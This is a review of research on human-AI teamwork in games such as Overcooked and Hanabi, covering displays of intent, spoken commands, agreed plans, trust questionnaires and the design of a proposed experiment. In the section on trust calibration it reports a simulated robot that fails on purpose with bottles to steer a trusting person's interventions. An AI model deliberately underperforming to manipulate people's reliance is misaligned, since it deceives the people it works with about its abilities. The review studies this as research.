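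*Design and Implementation of a Human-Robot Joint Action Framework* (2022) tested something closer to a display during shared work. Thirty-seven people and a robot moved 15 blocks across a table without colliding. The full system tracked the person's gaze to predict what they would do and showed them a traffic-light warning in an augmented-reality headset. It reduced errors and raised trust without increasing workload. The study also tested each part alone, which could help separate the effect of informing the robot through gaze tracking from that of informing the person through the warning light.

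More recent work suggests alternatives to displaying the next three steps. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), people tried to guess which objects a robot would collect and which door it would leave by. The robot described its plan from the beginning, from the end, or by giving the actions that best revealed its goal. The study found the last approach effective, but it measured only people's guesses. In Overcooked, such a display might skip three predictable steps down a corridor and show the turn at the end, giving the human more than 0.6 seconds' warning.

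An AI can also display what it thinks the human is trying to do. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, 2025) found that this did not significantly improve performance, although people's comments suggested that it helped them adjust their strategy and feel that they were collaborating. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) tested language-model teammates that could exchange messages with people, and the group without any messages had the highest scores.

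An AI's plan can also change while the human is reading it, as it did in Fernandes and Sardinha's study. A headset display in *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) addresses this by showing a mobile robot's route with two lines. A green line shows the overall path, which the robot calculates once, and a blue line shows the short-range path, which it keeps recalculating to avoid obstacles. A person can then see a detour without mistaking it for a change of destination.

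## Telling the AI what the human intends, and talking both ways

A person who sees an arrow on the kitchen floor can decide at once what to do about it, but an AI can't use a sentence that way unless its makers built in the ability. If a player says "one more", the AI has to work out what the player wants another of, find a series of actions that produces it, and start before the order expires. A typical neural network trained on Overcooked has no input for the sentence. Hu and Sadigh used a written instruction to train their Hanabi agents, but a player can't retrain a partner between turns.

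### From a spoken order to an action

In *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) built an AI partner that follows such commands. In their version of Overcooked, cooks chop and mix ingredients for several soups, each soup order has a deadline, and a neglected pot catches fire. Players can talk to the AI while cooking, or pause the game and type.

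The simplest design would send everything to one large language model, but the answer would take seconds, and players in this game make about three moves a second. Liu and colleagues therefore divided the work among three parts:

- **The Slow Mind** is a large model, GPT-3.5. It reads the order together with earlier orders and the state of the kitchen, and turns "one more" into "chop one more tomato". It then checks at intervals whether the job is done, and writes replies to the player.
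- **The Fast Mind** is a small model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. It picks the next job from a list of 21, such as chopping lettuce or serving a soup.
- **The Executor** is an ordinary script that plans a path and makes the movements.

Both models receive the player's order at the same time. The Fast Mind acts on the player's own words until the Slow Mind has interpreted them, so the AI can respond quickly to a clear order and correct its response to a vague one shortly afterwards.

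The AI also has to weigh the order against the score. For each possible job *a*, it calculates

log *P*(*a*) + *α* *V*(*a*)

and picks the job with the highest result. *P* is the probability that the Fast Mind gives to the job, and *V* is a value, set by hand, for how much the job helps the team. The weight *α* is small while an order is outstanding and larger once the AI has carried it out. A player's request can therefore outweigh a more profitable job, but only for a while. Hu and Sadigh's training formula struck a similar balance, but here the weight changes during the game.

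Liu and colleagues tested what each part contributes by removing it. They tried three kinds of orders, ten of each: orders with a quantity ("Chop 3 Lettuce"), hints ("Alice Soup is about to timeout!") and ambiguous orders ("Chop 1 more"). An order counted as successful if the AI completed it within a minute in at least three of five attempts.

| Partner | Delay before choosing a job | Quantity | Hint | Ambiguous |
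|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model and script | 4.16 s | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Small model and script | 2.30 s | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Both models and script | 1.07 s | 100% | 90% | 70% |

The large model was much better at resolving ambiguous orders, but its delay often ruined the cooking. The small model had trouble stopping. In one test, the human asked for a soup that customers ordered only once, and the small model kept making it for the rest of the game. A fourth version had no script, so the small model had to choose every movement itself, and it failed every order.

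### What the games with people measured

Sixty volunteers, fifteen in each of four kitchens, then played with the three partners in the table. They practised with every partner before playing one scored game with each.

| Kitchen | Large model and script | Small model and script | Both models and script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 80.9 | 92.5 | 114.4 |
| Bottleneck | 102.4 | 103.8 | 130.3 |
| Partition | 33.0 | 57.7 | 100.3 |
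| Quick | 60.8 | 71.2 | 117.2 |

The full system's lead was largest in Partition, where neither cook can complete an order alone, and in Quick, which has more orders at once and faster movement. Players also preferred the full system, and more of them found that its messages matched its actions.

These scores show that the full system is a better partner, but not how much the players' orders helped, because all three partners accepted orders. A faster AI would raise the score even if its partner never spoke, and the full system also did better in tests where the human said nothing. With people, it wasted fewer actions and caused fewer fires.

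Other researchers have avoided the delay by changing the game. In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, a person and an AI take turns moving a single token. A language module translates the person's messages for a separate planning module, and the game waits while the AI works. Sheng and Paleja kept Overcooked but advanced the game only after every player had chosen an action, so that the AI couldn't outpace the humans. For real-time play, researchers still split fast and slow thinking, as in *DPMT* (2025), which describes tests in three of the kitchens that Liu and colleagues designed.

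GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are long out of date, and a current model would probably interpret "one more" far more reliably. Delay is a separate problem, which the programs that language models wrote for Chirra and colleagues in 2026 avoid, but they can respond only to requests their code was written to handle.

### Agreeing on a plan before play

Delay hardly matters if the conversation happens before the game. In *Efficient Human-AI Coordination via Preparatory Language-based Convention*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let players tell ChatGPT what they wanted, for example that they would rather deliver soup than fetch onions. The system, HAPLAN, turned this into a numbered list of jobs for each cook. The player could reject the plan and say what was wrong with it. During the game, the AI carried out its list using two skills, fetching and delivering, that it had learned from human demonstrations.

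In 2023, when ChatGPT had to produce the plan in a single conversation, it got none right for two of the three preferences reported in the main results and 90% right for the third. Splitting the problem into five smaller questions, each in a fresh conversation, raised the figures to between 80% and 100%.

Through the plan, the human and the AI explicitly share their strategies. The AI learns what the human prefers, and the human learns which jobs the AI will do and in what order.

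Guan and colleagues first compared HAPLAN with three trained agents, pairing each with scripted partners that stuck to one habit, such as only putting tomatoes in the pot. HAPLAN scored highest in nine of ten combinations of kitchen and habit. This test favoured stated strategies because HAPLAN's planner takes the partner's preference as an input, while the trained agents had to detect it during play. The scripts also never changed habits, so the planner's information about them stayed correct.

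The test with real people was smaller. Twelve volunteers with little experience of the game played three rounds with each AI partner in a kitchen. They could talk to their partner before each round only when it was HAPLAN.

| Kitchen | Round 1, best rival | Round 1, HAPLAN | Round 3, best rival | Round 3, HAPLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circle | 140 | 138 | 160 | 168 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 350 | 338 | 368 | 384 |
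| Soup Coordination | 192 | 192 | 198 | 214 |
| Distant Tomato | 330 | 324 | 352 | 370 |
| Many Orders | 340 | 349 | 376 | 414 |

HAPLAN had no clear lead in the first round. By the third, it led the strongest rival by 4% to 10%, depending on the kitchen. The paper's summary gives an average improvement of 15%, but the average from these scores is about 7% over the strongest rival and 14% over the weakest. With only twelve people, even the direction of the smaller differences is uncertain.

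Tests with simulated partners can mislead. In Distant Tomato, HAPLAN beat its strongest rival by 41% and 27% with the two scripted partners, but by only 5% with people in their third round. Unlike the scripts, people adjust to a partner that doesn't understand them. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test directly whether rankings from simulated partners hold for people, and announces a 100-participant study to do so.

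One player's record suggests why HAPLAN's lead appeared only after the first round. This player first proposed that each cook use a separate pot, then noticed that delivering soup was quicker for a human and placing onions was quicker for the AI, and changed the plan to match. In the next game, the player had nothing to do while the soup cooked, so they kept the plan but began adding a few onions before fetching a dish. The first improvement came from telling the AI something new, while the second needed no new message because the player already knew what the AI would do.

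The experiment can't separate these two effects. HAPLAN's players also had time to think before each round, which the others may not have had, and pausing to plan may improve anyone's second game.

### Choosing the AI's settings

A player can also set the AI's behaviour with a few buttons, so the AI doesn't have to interpret language. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained an Overcooked partner to be controlled this way. In addition to the team's reward for each dish, the AI earned *ω*₁ for delivering a dish itself, *ω*₂ for putting an onion in a pot and *ω*₃ for putting soup on a plate. The researchers drew new values of *ω* at random for each training game and gave them to the network as an input. A negative value taught the AI to avoid that job. After training, changing the values immediately changes how the same network plays, without retraining.

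The researchers first checked that this partner could play. They set all three numbers to zero and hid them from 59 people. The participants scored higher with this partner than with an ordinary self-play partner in four of five kitchens.

In the main experiment, 116 people each played in two kitchens. In some rounds they chose whether to encourage, discourage or stay neutral on two of the AI's behaviours, delivering dishes and putting onions in pots. In other rounds they saw the settings but couldn't change them, or the settings were hidden. After each round they rated the AI on a 21-step scale. The table shows how much higher the ratings were than in rounds with hidden settings, after adjusting for the score.

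| Rating | Settings visible but fixed | Settings chosen by the player |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | +1.76 | +2.09 |
| Effective | +0.39 (not significant) | +1.55 |
| Enjoyable | +0.18 (not significant) | +1.39 |

The middle column shows how a stated strategy alone affected people's opinions. Seeing the settings made the AI seem more predictable, but not clearly more effective or more enjoyable to work with. Those ratings rose only when people could choose the settings. Choosing the settings didn't make the AI seem any more predictable than seeing them did, so people seem to value control for other reasons.

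People gave lower ratings when they thought the AI was ignoring its settings. Their ratings of effectiveness and enjoyment dropped more if they had chosen the settings themselves. An AI that asks for instructions and then doesn't follow them may therefore annoy people more than one that never asked.

When players could pick a partner for their last round in a kitchen, most were likely to pick the controllable one. Players earned a bonus for each dish, but they didn't always use this partner to score as many points as possible. In three kitchens, they tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people will give up some points for a predictable partner. They may be right, but players had tried at most three of the nine settings in each kitchen, so many probably didn't know which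 was best.

The ratings analysis adjusts for the score, so it doesn't show whether seeing or choosing the settings changed how well the teams played. In the 2024 Overcooked study by Paleja and colleagues, people who could edit the AI's decision tree scored higher in one kitchen than people who could only read it.

### Messages in both directions while cooking

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* is the most direct test of talking during play, because it compared games with messages from the human only, the AI only, both, and neither. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and intend.

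Players made three kinds of burger in a ring-shaped kitchen. The recipes share ingredients, so seeing a partner carry bread doesn't reveal which burger they are making. The AI ran on GPT-4o mini, with fixed rules to keep it working while the model was busy. Each person played three games with each of two versions, only one of which regularly wrote itself a short description of the human's habits, such as a preference for urgent orders, and adjusted its play. The researchers recruited 80 people and kept the data from 68. The table gives the average of each person's best score out of three games.

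| Who could send messages | People | AI without a model of the human | AI with a model of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| Human only | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| AI only | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |

Teams scored highest without messages and lowest with messages both ways, but the gap was only about 15 points, less than the value of a single beef burger. The paper reports that communication had a significant effect but doesn't give the test result. The evidence looks weaker from the published averages and standard deviations, which put the gap at only about one and a half times its standard error for either version of the AI. The scores also come from each person's best game, so they don't show how teams did in a typical one. But teams with two-way messages also had 0.77 more failures per game, such as missed orders and fires, than teams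 in which only the human could write (*p* < 0.01).

Most people who could write to the AI sent fewer than one message per game on average, which is too few to conclude that telling an AI your plans is useless. They controlled the cook with the arrow keys and the space bar and had to reach for the mouse to send a message, and many said that doing so increased their workload.

The available messages were also poorly suited to stating a strategy. Players chose from 11 ready-made buttons, most of them for saying that the team needed a particular item, such as a plate. No button let a player say "I'll cook the beef and you do the rest". The experiment therefore tested a rarely used way to request items, and it provides little evidence about what an AI could do if it knew the human's plan.

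The AI could write any message of up to ten words, but most people said they found it hard to pay attention to the messages and watched the AI's movements instead. Some said the messages kept them from doing a job the AI had already started. Others saw the AI announce one thing and do another, as players did with Fernandes and Sardinha's agent.

Giving the AI a model of the human didn't raise the score either. In a preliminary test with a scripted teammate, the AI averaged 136 points with such a model and 115.5 without it, over ten games each. With people, that advantage disappeared or shrank to a few points in every group. The paper reports that people felt better understood by the AI with the model (*p* < 0.001), and that this held in each group. But in the paper's table, the group in which only the human could write rated "I feel agent understand me" lower with the model, at an average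 of 3.59 out of 5, than without it, at 4.00.

### Showing people the AI's guess of their goal

An AI can display what it has inferred and let the human correct it, instead of asking the human to send a message. Amitai and two colleagues tested this with 279 people in a game without time pressure. The human walks to one of four stations, and the AI has to work out which one, collect the matching tool and bring it there. The team's score is the number of steps this takes, so the human wants a short path that also makes the destination clear to the AI.

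The AI starts by treating the four stations as equally likely to be the human's goal. Whenever the human steps away from a station, the AI multiplies that station's probability by 0.05 and rescales all four to add up to 100%. If the first step leads away from three stations, the fourth station's probability rises from 25% to 87%. A second such step raises it to 99%, past the 95% at which the AI commits to a goal.

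One group saw the stations that the AI still considered possible, another could see them by pressing a button, and a third saw nothing.

| Measure | Difference between the three groups |
|---|---|
| Steps taken | *F* = 0.036, *p* = 0.965 |
| Time taken | *F* = 0.075, *p* = 0.928 |
| Satisfaction | *F* = 2.24, *p* = 0.11 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | *F* = 1.455, *p* = 0.235 |

Unlike many of the studies in this field, this one was large enough for its null result to be informative. If the groups were about equal in size, the true difference in steps is unlikely to be more than about a third of a standard deviation.

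The researchers nevertheless conclude that the display improved how people experienced the collaboration. They base this on open-ended comments, which ChatGPT-4o sorted into themes and the first author then checked. About 49% of people with the permanent display described deliberately trying to influence the AI, and 36% of those without it said its behaviour confused them. These figures measure different things in different groups, so they don't show that the display reduced confusion. Among people who could call up the display, 45% complained that the AI was inefficient or unresponsive. The satisfaction questionnaire, which asked every group the same questions, showed no clear benefit.

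The design of the game may explain why the display didn't help. The AI moved towards the tool for the station it rated most likely and waited when it was unsure, so people could already infer much of its guess from its movements. Those who saw that the guess was wrong could correct it only by walking differently, which they would have done anyway. A button that let the human name the station would have removed the need to guess, but none of the groups had one.

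### Partners that infer the strategy from play

Telling an AI what the human intends helps less if the AI can quickly learn the same thing by watching. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* built an agent called TALENTS to do this in Overcooked. The researchers used records of games between AI agents to sort ways of playing into a small number of types, then trained TALENTS to respond well to each type.

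During a game, TALENTS predicts the human's next action once for each type and compares the predictions with what the human does. Suppose there are three types, all equally likely at first, and the human takes an action that the types would take with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the simplest version of the calculation, the types' weights become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. TALENTS then takes a small share of the total weight, say 6%, from the types in proportion to their weights and divides it equally among them, which gives 0.584, 0.302 and 0.114. It plays the response that suits the type with the highest weight.

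The sharing step matters because people change their minds. It keeps the weight of every type at 2% or more in this example, so a type that has fitted badly for two minutes can recover within a few actions. Without this step, the weight could become so small that recovery would take almost as long as the decline. The researchers tested this by swapping one AI partner for another halfway through a game. The version without sharing failed to adjust and scored lower in the second half.

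In the human study, 119 people each played three four-minute games, one with TALENTS and one with each of two rivals that didn't identify the partner's type in this way. Team scores differed between the three agents (*F*(2, 166) = 5.76, *p* = 0.003) and were highest with TALENTS. People also rated TALENTS higher for fluency and trust than the simpler rival. Biswas and colleagues report similar results for their salad-making agent, which also adapts without being told anything. Its results improved from one episode to the next while a rival's stayed flat, and people reported a lower workload with it.

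Neither study included participants who could tell the AI their strategy, so we can't directly compare this with having the AI watch them. In principle, watching takes no effort from the human, and it tracks what people do even when that differs from what they say. But TALENTS can recognise only the kinds of play that its types cover. It also has to wait for the human to act, and early actions may fit several types equally well. In the burger kitchen, for example, fetching bread is the right start for all three recipes, so a human who said "beef burger" at that moment would give the AI information it could not yet get by watching.

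*Efficient Teammate Adaptation with Language-assisted Progressive Intention Alignment* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) combines both methods, using prior information from language and the history of play to estimate a teammate's intention within a single game. A similar system could treat a human partner's stated intention as a starting guess and revise it if the human did something else.

### When planning aloud helps

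A short exchange with a language model can raise cooperation almost as much as repeated conversation. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a chatbot. A single exchange before the first round raised cooperation from 49% to 84%. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. The chatbot followed the rule it had stated and rarely cheated first, so there was little left to discuss. As in the games Crandall and colleagues studied, the players had separate scores, so we can't assume the effect would be as large in Overcooked. Further talk may add little there too, because a partner who reliably sticks to an agreed plan doesn't need to keep repeating it.

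Agreeing on a plan can also hurt a team. *TextCraft* (2026) compared otherwise identical teams of two language models, with and without a chat channel, in a strategy game. Chat hurt the strongest team because its members agreed on a slow plan for expansion. Once the researchers freed them from that plan, the same models kept pace with the silent team and used the chat to choose targets together. They shared a target in 30% of their kills, compared with 4% for the silent team. Each pairing played only 24 games, and no people took part.

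With people, well-timed messages have worked better than silence in at least one setting. In the user study in *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), people did simulated household tasks with a language-model agent that decided when a message was worth sending. They trusted it more than a silent version and needed fewer steps with it. The silent version saved the time spent on messages but lost more time to duplicated or misdirected work. Messages helped here and not in the burger kitchen, probably because household tasks leave more time to read than Overcooked does and partners in different rooms can't watch each other.

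Experience affects who benefits. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) gave people advice from a language model during a simulated rescue. They saved more victims per step, but not more in total. Eye tracking suggested that experts kept checking the scene themselves, while novices relied more on the advice. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), groups solved puzzles with a robot that ran on a language model. People who were used to such models solved the first two puzzles faster than those who weren't when the robot waited for someone to address it, but not when it joined in unprompted. This may be because the unprompted robot also reacted to remarks that people had meant for each other.

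The obvious next experiment with a cooking game is to let people plan with a current model before play and talk to it during play. *Recipe for Trust* (Papineni) describes such a study but gives no results.

Such an experiment will have to deal with a more basic problem, that people and language models may not come to mean the same thing by the same words. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) tested this with a task in which one partner describes images and the other identifies them. Pairs of people and pairs of AI models both developed shared descriptions and became accurate. Mixed pairs were less accurate and shared fewer words. When the researchers prompted the AI to talk more like a person, its descriptions shortened over time as people's do, but the mixed pairs still made more mistakes. One possible cause is that the AI, when describing images to a human, didn't adjust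 its wording based on whether its last description had worked.

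## What scores and trust ratings measure

In Le Guillou and colleagues' Overcooked study, seeing the AI's intentions raised people's trust but not the joint score. Whether that counts as better teamwork depends on what trust ratings and scores measure. A joint score measures how much a team achieved but not how the partners worked together. A trust rating measures a person's opinion of the partner, which may not match the partner's skill.

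### What the joint score leaves out

One strong partner can raise the joint score alone. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), 287 people played a game in which a person and an AI catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. Each person played with two of five AI partners. One, called Ignorant, planned its route as if it were alone and often took targets the person was already chasing. Another, called Omit, left those targets to the person.

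When the screen held at most five targets, teams with Ignorant scored highest, even though the people in those teams scored lowest. People who had to choose between Ignorant and another partner picked Ignorant only 20% of the time. Teams with Omit scored almost as high, and people picked Omit 65% of the time.

An easy task can also hide differences between partners. With up to 15 targets on the screen, the choice of partner affected people's own scores less because both players had plenty to catch. Hanabi has a maximum score of 25, so stating a strategy can add at most one point for a pair that already averages 24. It may change how such a pair plays without improving their score.

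### Counting how often partners use each other's work

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measured cooperation in Overcooked by counting how often one partner's action made the other's possible. They describe each action *a* by the conditions it needs, pre(*a*), and the conditions it creates, add(*a*). Two actions by different players are interdependent if

add(earlier action) ⊆ pre(later action),

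which means that the later action needs what the earlier one created.

Suppose a person puts an onion on the counter and the AI picks it up. The two actions are interdependent because the AI could pick up the onion only after the person put it there. If the onion ends up in a served soup, the handover is constructive and adds one to the count. If the AI puts the onion back and the person takes it again, the handover isn't constructive, because the onion has only returned to the person. If the AI ignores the onion and fetches another from the dispenser, the person has started a handover that the AI didn't complete.

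In the main study, 31 people played with four trained agents in two kitchens. The table gives the averages.

| AI partner | Counter Circuit, score | Counter Circuit, constructive handovers | Forced Coordination, score | Forced Coordination, constructive handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

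The number of handovers was strongly correlated with the score in Forced Coordination, where neither player can make a soup alone (*r* = 0.81, *p* < 0.001), but only weakly in Counter Circuit, where one player can (*r* = 0.19).

The strong correlation in Forced Coordination is partly due to the kitchen's layout. The averages there work out to about five points per handover, as expected if three onions and a dish must cross the counter for every 20-point soup. Counting handovers in that kitchen is therefore almost the same as counting soups. Handover counts add more information in Counter Circuit, where a team can reach the same score with or without cooperating.

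The agents in Counter Circuit failed to complete 70% to 98% of the handovers that people started. Some of these may not have been offers, since a person might put an onion down just to free their hands. But the agents also did badly with a scripted partner that kept passing onions. COLE averaged 0.6 constructive handovers with this partner, but would have averaged 4.4 if both had followed the onion-passing strategy.

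A low handover count doesn't prove that teamwork was poor. Two cooks who divide the kitchen and keep out of each other's way may coordinate well without handing anything over. The count also wouldn't capture the main benefit of Wang and colleagues' arrows, which seemed to help people step aside in time. More handovers can occur alongside a lower score, as they did when Berberian and colleagues showed people the intentions of a weak AI cook. The count is most useful together with the score, to see how a team reached it.

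### What the questionnaires ask

Many studies of fluency draw on a questionnaire by the robotics researcher Guy Hoffman, whose *Evaluating Fluency* (2019) compares several ways of measuring fluency. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) measured trust with four questions from an older questionnaire by Muir. The HRI Scale Database, a collection of questionnaires for research on people and robots, lists another trust questionnaire, the *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024), and gives the wording of a workload questionnaire in *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025).

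| Questionnaire | Sample items |
|---|---|
| Hoffman's fluency scale | "The human-robot team worked fluently together"; "The robot was uncooperative" |
| Muir's trust questions | "To what extent can you count on the robot to do its job?" |
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI | What percentage of the time will this robot be dependable? |
| NASA-TLX | "How much mental and perceptual activity was required?" |

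These questionnaires overlap more than their names suggest. Only two of Hoffman's eight items mention fluency. The others cover, for example, whether the robot was trustworthy, intelligent or important to the team's success, so a robot could get a higher fluency rating because people like it, even if the timing hasn't changed. In the HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), expert reviewers found that the scale met 6 of 13 guidelines for developing a questionnaire. They noted that its reliability and validity had been tested, but judged that the final items don't capture fluency as Hoffman defines it. Researchers can also measure fluency from the play, for instance by timing how long each partner stands idle.

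One of Muir's trust questions is how well the person can predict the robot's behaviour. Telling people the AI's strategy is supposed to make the AI more predictable, so it could raise the trust rating through this question alone, even if people relied on the AI no more than before.

In the full version of the NASA-TLX, people rate six kinds of demand and then say how much each one mattered, which gives a weighted average. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) points out that researchers often skip the weighting, so two studies that report a TLX score may have calculated it differently. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, by Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, discusses wider doubts about how researchers define and measure mental workload.

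The result of a game can also affect the ratings players give afterward. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people who won with an AI teammate gave it an average trust rating of 3.36, compared with 2.44 from those who lost or drew. With only 21 games, the difference could be due to chance, but the same effect could explain the higher trust ratings in Hu and Sadigh's Hanabi study.

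### Trust, reliance and the partner's skill

Trust ratings record how much people say they trust a partner, which can differ from how much they rely on it. A person who leaves a soup for the AI to serve is relying on it, even if they later give it a low trust rating. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people who received advice from an AI, and argues that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on the AI at the right times. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice.

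Counting how often people accept an AI's advice doesn't measure how well they catch its mistakes. If an AI is right 80 times out of 100, a person who always agrees with it will also be right 80 times but will catch none of its 20 mistakes.

The same problem arises in Hanabi, where people rely on their partner when they play a card immediately after a hint. In the games Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed, people who did this equally often with all three partners would usually have been right with Full and Intentional but wrong much more often with Outer.

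Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches what the partner can do. Chen and colleagues give an example in which more trust lowers the score. A robot clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever it reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The team earns the following points:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
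|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

If the robot drops the glass nine times out of ten, trusting it with the glass earns the team an average of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−9) = −7.8 points, while stepping in earns 0. Letting the robot try is better than stepping in only if it succeeds more than three times out of four.

Chen and colleagues used data from 222 people to model how trust changes as a robot succeeds or fails, and simulated robots with different aims. For this test they lowered the value of a bottle to 0.3 points. The robot that aimed for the highest score sometimes failed with the bottles on purpose, so that a trusting person would step in when it reached for the glass. It averaged −1.36 points, while a robot that aimed for the highest trust averaged −1.65.

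The robot couldn't speak, so it communicated by failing on purpose. Saying "I usually drop glasses" might have lowered trust and raised the score in the same way, without wasting any bottles. If so, this useful statement would have looked like a failure in a study that measured only trust.

More trust can help when the robot is reliable. In an online experiment with 201 people, the robot never failed. It either moved the bottles first to build trust or started with the glass. Teams scored higher when it started with the bottles (*p* = 0.006), because people stepped in less often when it reached for the can and the glass.

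### High scores with a partner people dislike

Players can also strongly dislike a partner that helps them score well. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two bots. One, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules. The other was trained with Other-Play, the method Hu, Lerer and colleagues developed to avoid private codes. The researchers didn't tell players which bot they were playing with.

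Scores did not clearly differ between the bots (*p* = 0.709). But when players compared the two directly, they favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which bot they trusted more, understood better and found more reliable. Players were split only on which bot caused more mental workload.

Three players reached 24 points with the Other-Play bot. Over three games with each bot, their totals were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

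Players' comments suggest that Other-Play frustrated them by failing to act on their hints. One said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". A low workload with this bot often meant that the player had given up trying to work with it, so a lower workload isn't always a good sign.

The 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 less experienced ones did, but both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts normally rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. A description of Other-Play's habits might therefore have helped the experts most, but the study didn't test this.

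### What predicts a good rating

In its 2025 study of 241 players, the group examined more closely why people like some partners better than others. Each person played four games with each of two bots, drawn from a set of eight. The researchers combined answers to six questions into a teamwork rating with a maximum of 35. The questions covered teamwork, trust, predictability, how well the player and the bot understood each other, and how well the team would do in future.

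The joint score explained only about 12% of the variation in this rating (*r* = 0.35), or about 4% excluding one bot that moved at random (*r* = 0.20). The researchers also measured how each bot played with other AIs, but even the best of those measures correlated only modestly with the rating when they excluded the random bot (*r* = 0.33).

How often a bot made obviously bad moves predicted its teamwork rating about as well as the joint score did. When the random bot was excluded, a bot that discarded cards it knew to be playable one percentage point more often had a rating about 9 points lower. That estimate comes from only seven bots, which also differed in other ways, so it doesn't prove that the discards lowered the ratings.

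More direct evidence comes from a button that players could press whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the presses after the AI played a card, 43% were for a card that wouldn't fit, based on information the AI already had.

In the 2025 study, some of the highest ratings went to bots trained by off-belief learning, a method that discourages private conventions, so people don't dislike learned partners in general. SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings to each other, which is hard to reconcile with the strong preference for SmartBot in 2021. The mix of players may explain the difference, because most of the 2021 players were experienced and the less experienced ones had rated the two bots about equally.

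A good move can also look bad to a person who doesn't see the reason for it. Siu and colleagues suggest training the AI to avoid such moves or explaining them to people beforehand. Telling people the AI's strategy could therefore be useful even when it doesn't raise the score, though the study didn't test whether an explanation would improve the ratings.

### Whether more trust at the same score is a benefit

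Extra trust may count as a benefit because, outside an experiment, people can stop using a partner they don't like. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, tested this kind of choice with 301 people, who each played a game with an AI and then decided whether to play the next one with the same AI or alone. How warm and competent the AI seemed predicted this decision better than the score did. The players had separate scores and could gain at each other's expense, so warmth may matter less in a fully cooperative game. Still, a statement that improves people's impression of a good partner could keep them playing with it, which might raise scores only after the experiment has ended.

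*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review that found under-reliance on AI to be more common than over-reliance. If people start out too sceptical of a capable partner, more trust makes their opinion of it more accurate.

However, people may come to depend on a poor partner. *AI, Take the Wheel* also cites a study in which doctors changed correct diagnoses to match an AI's suggestions. An unchanged score in a short experiment doesn't rule out this danger, because the task may have given people few chances to rely on the AI when it was wrong. In another kitchen, the same trust might lead them to give more work to an AI that cooks badly.

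People may not perform better even when their trust matches the AI's skill. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes an experiment in which showing people the AI's confidence helped them judge when to trust it but didn't improve their performance. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) simulated people whose trust matched the AI's skill. Their accuracy rose by about 2.6 percentage points with a strong AI and hardly at all with a weak one. Both results concern advice on separate decisions, which people can ignore more easily than an AI partner working in the same kitchen in Overcooked.

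Extra trust is therefore a benefit only if people had underestimated their partner. Le Guillou and colleagues' AI cook was weak, so trusting it more was probably not a benefit. The same increase would be easier to justify with one of the stronger AI partners of late 2026, as long as people relied on it for the jobs it does well.

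## How to design a study that isolates the effect of the statement

People in Hu and Sadigh's Hanabi experiment scored much higher when they had read the AI's rule, but knowing the rule is only one possible reason. Any text might have made them play more carefully, and plain advice about hints might have helped just as much. Nobody has run a larger study to separate these explanations, but one could do so by giving different people different texts and keeping everything else the same.

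Suppose the AI partner follows the colour rule. It names a colour to mark playable cards and plays the cards that the human marks this way. It could be a trained network like the one from 2023 or a program written by a current language model. Its policy must stay fixed so that every participant plays with the same partner.

### What to tell the players

Each player reads one of these texts, or none, before the first game. All four are 29 words long.

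| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| True description | "If you name a colour, the AI will play the cards you point out. If the AI names a colour, the cards it points out are ready to play." |
| Placebo | "When you give a hint, the AI takes it into account. When the AI gives a hint, it has looked at your cards and the stacks on the table." |
| Instruction | "Name a colour only to point out cards that are ready to play. If you receive a colour hint, play the cards it covers. Use numbers for everything else." |
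| False description | "If you name a number, the AI will play the cards you point out. If the AI names a number, the cards it points out are ready to play." |

The text stays on the screen during every game, so a low score can't be the result of forgetting it.
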